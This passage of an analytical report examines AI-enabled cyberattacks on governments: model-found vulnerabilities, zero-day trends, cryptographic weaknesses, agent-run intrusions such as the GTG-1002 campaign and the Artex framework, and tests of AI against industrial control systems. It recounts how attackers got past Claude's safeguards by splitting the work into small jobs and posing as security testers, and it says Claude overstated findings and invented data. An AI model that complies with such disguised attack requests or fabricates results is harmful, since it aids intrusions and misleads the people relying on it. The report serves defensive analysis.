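Another objection is that smaller models could also have found the flaws. In an independent test, all eight open-weight models identified one of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One of them used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. This undermines the idea that only a very large, restricted model can recognise such a flaw. But recognising an error in the right few lines is much easier than finding those lines. In the FreeBSD case,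 Mythos Preview searched hundreds of files for several hours and then wrote the exploit, and the test doesn't show that a small model could do either.

Critics cited this result to play down Anthropic's claims, but it isn't reassuring for a government. If a model that anyone can download finds flaws of this kind, restricting access to Mythos Preview protects less than it appears to.

Outside evaluations suggest that Claude Mythos is a large improvement over earlier models but still has limits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered results from about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more capable than earlier ones but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably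 on its own. Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

The severity of the thousands of other findings remains disputed. Professional reviewers whom Anthropic hired gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The security researcher Patrick Garrity later found that Mythos rated about 90% of its findings as highly severe, while the software's maintainers rated closer to 60% that way. Neither group is a perfect judge. The reviewers were working for Anthropic, and the maintainers know how people use their programs but also have to fix the flaws. Even at the lower figure, more than half of the findings would be serious.

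### Counting zero-days

If models make new flaws easier to find and exploit, attackers should be using more zero-days, and the recorded number has risen. Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the August count. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. But zero-days are not fully independent, because attackers may use several flaws in one attack, as the SharePoint attackers did. August may also have been an unusually bad month, and a single month doesn't establish a trend.

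The harder problem is that the count covers only the zero-days that someone caught attackers using. Defenders also have AI, and better detection would raise the count even if attackers had changed nothing. Using AI may also make attackers easier to catch. Google's analysts found that automated attack tools are faster but less stealthy, and leave many traces. A gang using an easily detected AI agent is then more likely to appear in the count than a careful intelligence service, so the count could rise faster than the actual use of zero-days.

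Investigators can sometimes work out when attackers first used a flaw, which could help separate the explanations. If only detection had improved, investigators would find flaws sooner after first use and uncover more old campaigns, while the number of flaws coming into use each month stayed level. If attackers were finding more flaws, that number would rise. Signs of AI in the exploits, such as the invented severity score in the May case, would strengthen the link to AI. The monthly totals contain neither kind of evidence, so they fit the claim that AI is helping attackers find zero-days but don't establish it.

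Raw counts of exploits are even less informative. After PHP's developers fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Models can evidently produce convincing fakes as well as working attacks. But the exposure window opens with the first exploit that works, however many others fail. If only 1% of 300 exploits worked, attackers would still have three. Defenders also lose time on the failures, because they have to test exploits to learn which ones are dangerous.

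### When the flaw is in the encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A related technique, the *digital signature*, lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Governments rely on both to keep secrets and to stop strangers from sending commands to their machines.

Most flaws in encryption are ordinary programming errors. Mythos Preview found several in widely used cryptography libraries, the code that other programs use to encrypt data. Some of these flaws could let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, or decrypt private communications. The owner of such a library can repair it like any other program.

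A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, even those that implement it correctly. No patch can restore the method's strength, so its users have to replace it in every program and device. Two computers that exchange messages must both support the replacement. The exposure window therefore lasts for years.

By July 2026, Anthropic had shown that models could contribute to attacks of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other was a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full version's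 safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up that is harder to demonstrate. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

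### The discoveries announced in December 2026

On 2 December, the US agencies NSA and CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director disclosed that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

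Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed. Britain's NCSC had already confirmed the discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

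The companies and agencies have not named the algorithms, published the methods, or said how much weaker the algorithms have become. Whitehouse would not say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can. A mathematical weakness can range from a modest shortcut that still leaves an attack impractical to a method that recovers keys within hours. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In a statement two days later, the companies confirmed that there were weaknesses but did not claim a practical break.

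The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, because those rely on different mathematics. They also say there is no immediate threat to the public. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. He said the threat would remain "the domain of national security", which still gives foreign ministries reason for concern. Under the cost rule, C may be far too high for a gang but within the budget of a large state.

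Some of the early confusion arose because Anthropic had published different research on 30 November. That work concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards, whose security depends on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It described a theoretical attack using a quantum computer, and Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic saw no practical break but had become "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' mathematics over the long run. The unpublished discoveries are unrelated to this work. Governments are therefore moving away from algorithms with a newly found weakness towards standards that this weakness doesn't affect, but whose own mathematics looks slightly less secure than before.

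Secrecy delays attackers, though probably not for a fixed amount of time. A published fix shows them where to look, and the December announcements also help them a little by revealing that weaknesses exist and are not in the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings. But if two companies could make such discoveries separately within months, a third group with a comparable model might do so too. And because the weaknesses have always existed, an intelligence service may have found them earlier and kept quiet.

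### Stealing data now to read it later

A spy agency can copy messages protected by old encryption today and store them until it has a way to read them. Woollacott (2026) reports in *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* that security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later" and treat it as a leading concern. Changing the encryption later protects new messages but not the copies an adversary already holds.

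A simple rule known as *Mosca's inequality*, after the mathematician Michele Mosca, shows when this becomes a problem. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and Z the years until an adversary can break the old method. The organisation is already too late to protect everything if

X + Y > Z.

Suppose that a foreign ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years and that it needs four years to migrate to new encryption, roughly the time left until the NCSC's end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The last messages sent under the old encryption must then stay secret until year 14. If an adversary can break that encryption 12 years from now, it could read messages from the third and fourth years while they are still sensitive. Migrating in two years instead of four would protect all the messages.

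Now suppose a new mathematical attack brings the break forward to year 8. X alone is then larger than Z, so the ministry would be too late even if it could migrate immediately. Messages from the past two years would become readable before their secrecy expired. Faster migration would still limit the damage, since every year on the old encryption adds another year of readable messages.

The December discoveries may have shortened Z for some algorithms, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Organisations control Y, and several have cut it. Otto reports that a US executive order moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and users of well-maintained online services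 will get it automatically. The remaining systems are likely to include many of the hardest to change.

The inequality treats the break as a single date, but the first attack may be so expensive that a state uses it on only a few messages. Z would then differ for each secret. An adversary would first decrypt the messages it already knows to be important, so the ministry's effective deadline would come before a town council's.

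Digital signatures need a different calculation, because the danger is that an adversary will forge new ones after the break, and it gains little by storing old ones. X therefore drops out, and the organisation is in trouble if Y > Z. Removing X makes the test easier to pass, but some equipment can't accept new cryptography, so its Y is its remaining service life. A controller that will be used for another 20 years fails the test if a break comes in 12. The NSA's guidance tells operators to identify equipment they can't patch and decide what to do about it.

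Organisations may also have to migrate more than once. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, because the world was already choosing and testing new methods. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. If one of the new standards fails, its users will face the same inequality again. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore treats the ability to swap algorithms as part of the migration. An agency that knows where it uses each algorithm and buys equipment that can accept a replacement will have a smaller Y next time.

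## Break-ins carried out by AI agents

An attacker who knows of a flaw in a program or cipher still has to choose a victim, get into its network, spread from the first machine to others and copy the useful files. People used to do most of this themselves, with scripts for the tedious parts. Since 2025, investigators have reported break-ins in which AI agents did most of the work, and government agencies were among the victims.

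### Degrees of autonomy

Companies and journalists call quite different kinds of attack "autonomous". In an *advisory* attack, the model supplies plans or code and a person carries out each step. In a *supervised* attack, the model operates the hacking tools but waits for a person's approval at key points. In an *unattended* attack, someone starts the system and the model carries out the whole break-in without further human input. Even then, a person has built or downloaded the system and has some use for the results.

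The limits on an attack depend on how much a person is involved. If the AI only gives advice, the attack goes no faster than the person carrying it out. If the AI acts under supervision, the attack goes as fast as someone can approve or reject its requests, so one operator can run many attacks at once. If the AI runs unattended, the attack is limited mainly by computing power and the number of weakly protected targets.

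The FortiGate campaign of February 2026 was mostly advisory, because the attacker followed the models' plans and got stuck when those plans failed. The credential theft that took less than six hours is harder to classify, since the agents worked unattended only after the attacker had broken in. An operation can therefore be advisory at one stage and unattended at another.

A model's share of the work in an attack can also differ from its share of the decisions. It might do 99% of the work and still need a person's permission before every serious step.

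### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented supervised attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, published its account in November, and attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

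The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of real cybersecurity firms who were testing their clients' defences. This got them past Claude's safety training for long enough to launch the campaign, though the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

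Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered the targets and posed as security testers |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the move to active exploitation |
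| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on internal systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that operators could resume it or pass it on | Apparently handed lasting access to other teams |

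Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than anyone could type. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. If the shortest human times went with Claude's shortest times, and the longest with its longest, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the time spent in these examples.

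This is lower than Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20% for human effort across the campaign, presumably because the overall figure includes work such as choosing targets. Even the overall figure could be too low, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude and would have missed the hours that operators spent building the framework or planning elsewhere.

A supervised attack can still be large because approving its steps takes little of an operator's time. If each break-in needs ten minutes of attention in four hours, one operator could in theory supervise 24 at once. People still decided whether to attack, which sensitive systems to enter and what to steal, so the campaign was not an unattended attack, although Anthropic describes it as "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

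Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one in six targets were breached. The company says Claude gained access to major technology companies and government agencies. For access to targets like these, an intelligence service would find even that success rate worthwhile, especially when each failure takes so little staff time.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. If checking raised the attention each break-in needed from ten minutes to 30, the same operator could supervise eight instead of 24. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller for tasks whose results an agent can test. An agent can try a password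 to see whether it works, but it has no similar test for whether a stolen document matters.

Security researchers outside the company reasonably criticised the report for giving little technical evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published no internet addresses, malware samples or other traces that defenders could look for in their records. It also didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. The company says it gave information to the authorities and affected organisations, but outsiders can't check the number of targets, the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution. Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, since the report recommends AI for cyber defence.

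The criticism is less relevant to the claim that agents can do this sort of work. Anthropic reported that the group used mostly standard open-source tools and that its contribution was to connect them to a model. Other investigators have since found attackers doing the same.

### A system that needs no approval

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system that appears to have worked without human approval. Otto reports that the group's analysts believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion.

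Google calls the system exploit_agent. It monitors widely used software for fixes, identifies the flaw each one corrects, then writes and launches an exploit. An owner's exposure window can therefore open when none of the attackers are working. The system uses both leading commercial models and models that run on the attackers' own machines. Investigators also found scripts for exploring a victim's internal network, guessing passwords and installing *webshells*, small hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells.

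It is not entirely clear how little people did. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes the human involvement as "limited", which is a weaker claim than that there was none. The two descriptions may refer to different things. Someone had to write the system and give it access to commercial models, and a configuration file contained instructions for doing so. Google's claim is about what happened after that. It is hard to prove from recovered files, which can more easily show that a program was able to run unattended than that nobody was watching it.

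The word "first" also applies only to attackers' tools, because an OpenAI agent had already breached the development platform Hugging Face that summer, apparently without aiming at specific targets.

Data on the attackers' server suggested that their targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. These are less important targets than the government agencies in Anthropic's report, possibly because of how the attackers' system works. It starts from a newly published fix and can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. That suits a criminal who will take any victim, but a spy who wants one ministry's files may wait a long time for a flaw that affects that ministry.

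In the same research, Google saw attackers using Cairn and PentAGI, two open-source attack frameworks, to target an aerospace organisation in the United States, a more typical espionage target, and organisations across Asia. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls the American case an intrusion, while Otto writes only that the activity targeted the organisation. The use of these frameworks doesn't establish how autonomous the attack was, because they automate stages of an attack and an operator may still step in between stages.

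Attackers needed less preparation than they had in 2025. GTG-1002 had built its own framework, whereas anyone could download Cairn or PentAGI.

### Artex

Artex drew more official attention than any other framework. A Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security testing. Criminals and spies were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

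An Artex user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into commands and runs them. Artex has no model of its own but can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, or others such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. The small, cheap DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on the copies that attackers controlled. The FBI notes that these models showed no obvious safeguards when a user presented the work as penetration testing. An AI company that blocks an Artex user may achieve little, because the user can switch to another model.

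Artex usually attacks by trying many exploits for known, unpatched flaws (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The FBI found that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Microsoft says this takes minutes in some cases, depending on the settings and the victim's defences.

The FBI says Artex needs little human input once a user has set the goal, so some of these attacks would run almost unattended. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) stresses that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. How autonomous an Artex attack is probably depends more on its operator than on the software.

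*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) names the engineer as Li Puhua. In a statement on 8 October, he said that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. He also took the code offline, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained in circulation. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number of attackers is lower, but removing the original code fairly clearly did not stop the tool from spreading.

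Counts of victims need similar care. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, Artex users stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The alert also describes an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. In the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried six days later, the attack led only to "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. Both versions give the same number, but the attempted sign-ins may not have given the attackers access.

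Official concern grew quickly. In September, Google had seen only the more advanced attackers beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising organisations on how to defend themselves against attacks that use agents. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany also issued warnings.

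In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a warning dated 30 November, the American agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the tools used familiar techniques against familiar vulnerabilities, but tried more routes into more organisations, faster.

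*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached. The Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture departments had all suffered recent incidents, but AI may not have played a part in each of them. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), officials attributed most of that autumn's widespread outages to technical faults.

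### The breaches of American agencies

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had most likely used Artex to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Early signs had pointed to China in November, and officials told the newspaper that they had since become more confident, though they were surer of some points than others.

| Claim | What officials have said |
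|---|---|
| China-affiliated hackers broke into an intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other spy agencies | They are quite confident |
| China-linked hackers using Artex compromised the FBI's National Crime Information Center | Some officials and outside experts think it likely |
| China-linked hackers using Artex broke into the Agriculture Department | Some officials and outside experts think it likely |
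| AI allowed the hackers to carry out several intrusions in quick succession | They think it most likely |
| The breaches did serious damage | Unclear |

Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) gives the confident judgement, and Constantin gives the more tentative ones. American police use the National Crime Information Center database to look up wanted people and stolen property, so a serious breach of it could affect police work across the country. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), it is also uncertain whether the hackers went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns.

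Accounts conflict on whether the hackers reached classified systems. The headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* refers to "classified CIA, FBI systems". The Reuters article underneath it calls the networks only "sensitive", and Reuters could not verify the original report. IANS and Inquisitr describe the intelligence system as unclassified. Analysts used it for *open-source intelligence*, information gathered from public sources such as news and social media. The unclassified version is better supported, and "classified" in the headline may be a misstatement of "sensitive".

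An unclassified system can still be useful to a spy because analysts' searches could reveal which people and places interest the CIA, even if the material they search is public. There is no public evidence that the hackers obtained records of these searches.

Nearly everything known about who carried out these breaches comes from The New York Times. The other outlets mostly repeat its reporting, so their agreement adds little confirmation. The CIA declined to comment, and the FBI and the Agriculture Department did not answer the newspaper's questions. By that evening, none of the three agencies had said publicly who was responsible.

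China rejected the accusation. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, said Beijing opposed the spread of disinformation for political purposes and the use of cybersecurity "to smear China". He also called for countries to work together to write new rules on AI and cybersecurity.

The FBI issued another notice the next day, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). A presidential order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The notice says that campaigns using AI had targeted government and law enforcement, among others, since at least October. It doesn't name the victims or the culprits.

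### Speed against noise

Agents work quickly, but they are easy to notice. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, told Nextgov/FCW that users of such tools were "trading off on stealth". CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, and the FBI lists other signs, such as new account names that appear within seconds. Some Artex users left the word "artex" in the label that a program sends when it contacts a website.

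Noise helps defenders only if they react in time. Let T be the time an attacker needs to gain control and D the time defenders need to notice the attack and stop it. The attacker gains control if T < D. In the table, the three-hour figure is the upper end of the range for fast intrusions in the FBI's alert, and the other figures are invented.

| Attack | T | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human team | 10 days | 60 days | The attackers gain control and stay for 50 days |
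| AI agents, with staff responding | 3 hours | 8 hours | The attackers gain control and have 5 hours to use it |
| AI agents, with an automatic response | 3 hours | 10 minutes | The defenders stop the attack |

In the middle row, the agents are far easier to detect than the human team but still succeed. This is why the FBI recommends that systems automatically cut off stolen accounts and isolate affected machines, and that staff review those decisions afterwards.

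Noisy agents can also make up for a low success rate by attacking more targets. For example, agents that attacked 200 organisations and got into 5% of them would breach 10, while a careful team that attacked 10 and got into 40% would breach only four. Attacks on this scale do happen. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that a group connected to China had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, though some of these attacks may have failed.

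Noisy break-ins, however, are a bigger problem for long-term spies than for thieves. A thief who wants a customer database needs only a few hours, but a spy following a government's negotiations needs months. The number of networks breached is therefore a poor measure of a spy's success. If the careful team stays in its four networks for a year, it has 1,460 days of access in total. If defenders remove the agents from their ten networks after three days, the agents have had 30.

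Attackers can use agents for the break-in and quieter methods afterwards. GTG-1002 seems to have done this when it handed its access to other teams. Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, among the users of Artex, and the group also has experience staying hidden. The US government blames it for a long compromise of national telecommunications networks that threatened the FBI's wiretap systems.

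Attackers can easily remove some of these signs, such as the word "artex", and the FBI warns that they already disguise such labels as authorised security scans. The bursts of activity are harder to avoid because they result directly from working fast. An operator can slow the agents down, but then loses part of their advantage.

### How far attribution can be trusted

Investigators have traditionally identified hacking groups partly by their habits, such as the tools they write and the mistakes they repeat. These habits are less useful for telling groups apart when the groups share a framework. Two groups that run Artex with the same DeepSeek model may leave very similar traces. AI can also make a small group look like a large one, as the FortiGate attacker's custom tools did.

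The use of Artex is weak evidence of a Chinese attacker. As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators initially think a China-linked group and someone else are equally likely to be behind a break-in. If China-linked groups use Artex in 40% of their break-ins and other attackers use it in 20%, finding Artex raises the chance of a China-linked group from 50% to 67%. If both use it equally often, the chance stays at 50%. The real difference may not be large, since the FBI says that a variety of malicious actors use the tool. The nationality of Artex's author is irrelevant because anyone can download it. The popularity of Chinese models among attackers is also weak evidence, since the models are cheap and permissive for everyone.

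Internet addresses have a similar weakness. In its December notice, the FBI listed about a hundred of them and warned that attackers may use rented cloud machines whose addresses later pass to innocent customers. It advised organisations to check an address against other evidence before acting on it.

The link between exploit_agent and Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code. These suggest who wrote the program or who was meant to use it, but attackers copy code from one another, and someone could add Russian comments to mislead investigators. Google sensibly did not name a group or a state.

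Officials may have much better evidence about the American breaches, such as intercepted messages or informants, which they would have good reason to keep secret. Some of the evidence comes from a security company, SpyCloud, which gave The New York Times its research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says that China's hackers are often among the first to use a better tool. This makes the accusation plausible, but it isn't evidence about any particular break-in.

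China-affiliated hackers probably broke into the unclassified intelligence system, since officials are quite confident of this and have grown more so. The attributions for the FBI database and the Agriculture Department are weaker, and better evidence could overturn them.

If shared tools make attackers harder to tell apart, R in the cost rule falls along with C, because a government is less likely to punish a rival it can't confidently identify. But even a government that identifies its attacker may not respond. President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China; they spy on us," shortly before a November summit with China's president.

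## Tests against power, water and classified systems

Most of the attackers described so far wanted data or money. An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water has to get further, into the *industrial control systems*, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and generators. Companies and governments have begun testing whether AI models can break into these systems. They have also tested models against hardened office networks and, in one disputed case, classified government systems.

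### How a waterworks differs from an office

Plants rely heavily on *programmable logic controllers*, small computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. Engineers call such equipment operational technology, or OT. A utility may keep a controller for decades, and some controllers can't accept updates. Installing a fix may mean stopping the plant. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, Sabin (2026) notes that even testing an upgrade can disrupt a service, and that many operators are short of staff and money.

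Faster exploit writing adds relatively little exposure at a plant that slow repairs already leave exposed for months. Suppose a plant installs fixes only at a yearly shutdown, so a new fix waits about 182 days on average. If models cut the time to a working exploit from 20 days to one, the average exposure window grows from about 162 days to 181, or by 12%. The same change nearly tripled the window for the office that always patched after 30 days.

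The harder problem for an attacker has been knowing what to do once inside. An attacker who controls an office computer can copy its files immediately, but one who controls a pump needs to know what depends on it and which safety devices will react. In October 2022 Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid during a missile attack. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the unit had spent months learning the logic of the substations' control systems. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) presents this kind of knowledge as the main barrier to physical damage.

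Experts quoted by Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, say that the expertise and effort needed to attack operational technology (OT) have often discouraged hackers, and that AI now reduces how much of each is needed. A model can help with knowledge that is written down, such as manuals for obscure controllers. It could also interpret a particular plant's engineering drawings, but the attacker would have to steal them first. A model can't reach a controller that has no network connection or stop a mechanical relief valve from opening.

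Kaspersky, a Russian security company, expects some of the private knowledge to leak because industrial firms are asking public chatbots about their engineering problems. This could help an attacker only if developers trained a model on those questions and the model reproduced the useful details.

If an attack succeeds, many operators can't manage for long without their computers. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

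### Attack plans and laboratory equipment

The most widely reported study testing models against industrial targets came from Frenos, a cybersecurity company, in October 2026. Its researchers gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to achieve a specific objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the models tried to construct a complete attack plan.

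| Models | Share of complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so it is hard to tell why three supposedly leading ones did worse than one that anyone can download. They may have known less about industrial systems, or they may have refused more often. If refusals caused the low scores, an attacker who got around the safeguards would get much better results from those models.

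The models wrote plans but did not carry them out. They also started with information about the target that a real attacker would have to collect. However, Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers used a simple setup and that better supporting software could have improved the scores.

A 36% success rate would matter less if attackers could try again. Three independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one good plan. But the attacker has to recognise the good one, and testing plans in a plant is riskier than testing exploits on a web server, where a failure usually has few consequences. A wrong command in a plant may alert the operators or trip a safety system.

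*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated OT laboratory at Booz Allen, a large American government contractor. The models moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them. In one measurement, they got from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Because the models carried out their actions instead of only planning them, this is better evidence than the Frenos plans that unfamiliar equipment need not stop a model. It does not establish that a model could damage a working plant, where staff may notice equipment moving and physical safeguards may limit the movement.

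In another laboratory test, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for an old flaw in one manufacturer's controller so that it worked on another device. A Forescout researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had helped confirm the flaw on the second controller and build the exploit. Forescout thought significant hurdles remained before anyone could repeat the attack without human guidance. Porting an exploit matters in this field because plants use many different controllers, and an attacker once had to redo much of the work for each.

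Defenders can save labour in the same way. Working with Anthropic, staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government research centre, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took far less time than a human expert would have needed.

### AI in attacks on real utilities

The clearest documented case is an attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the attack was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security discovered the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to assess the danger to the utility's control systems.

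The unidentified attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, with Claude doing most of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, nobody had given Claude any background on industrial systems, but it still identified one server on the network as a gateway towards the utility's operational equipment and an important target. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

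Claude supplied the kind of knowledge that had been scarce. An ordinary data thief might not have recognized that server and might have passed over it. But this line of attack failed because Claude couldn't guess a password, and the attacker would still have had to work out how to disrupt a water supply.

American agencies described a second campaign in August. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that unidentified hackers were looking for Siemens S7 controllers exposed to the internet and had disguised AI-generated exploit scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture among the sectors at risk. The agencies called this "an active threat", but they described reconnaissance and tool development,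 which is weaker evidence than a plant shutdown would be.

Some groups hardly need a model to attack utilities. CISA and other agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has attacked controllers in the American government facilities, water and energy sectors since at least March 2026. Help Net Security explains that the group uses the manufacturers' configuration software rather than an exploit. Where controllers are this easy to reach, C was already low before AI, and a model could help only by letting attackers target more plants or better choose what to change in each.

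In the cases with documented AI use, models helped attackers find and approach industrial equipment, but there is no public evidence that they helped anyone damage it. In *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, nonetheless forecasts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap".

### The UK institute's simulated networks

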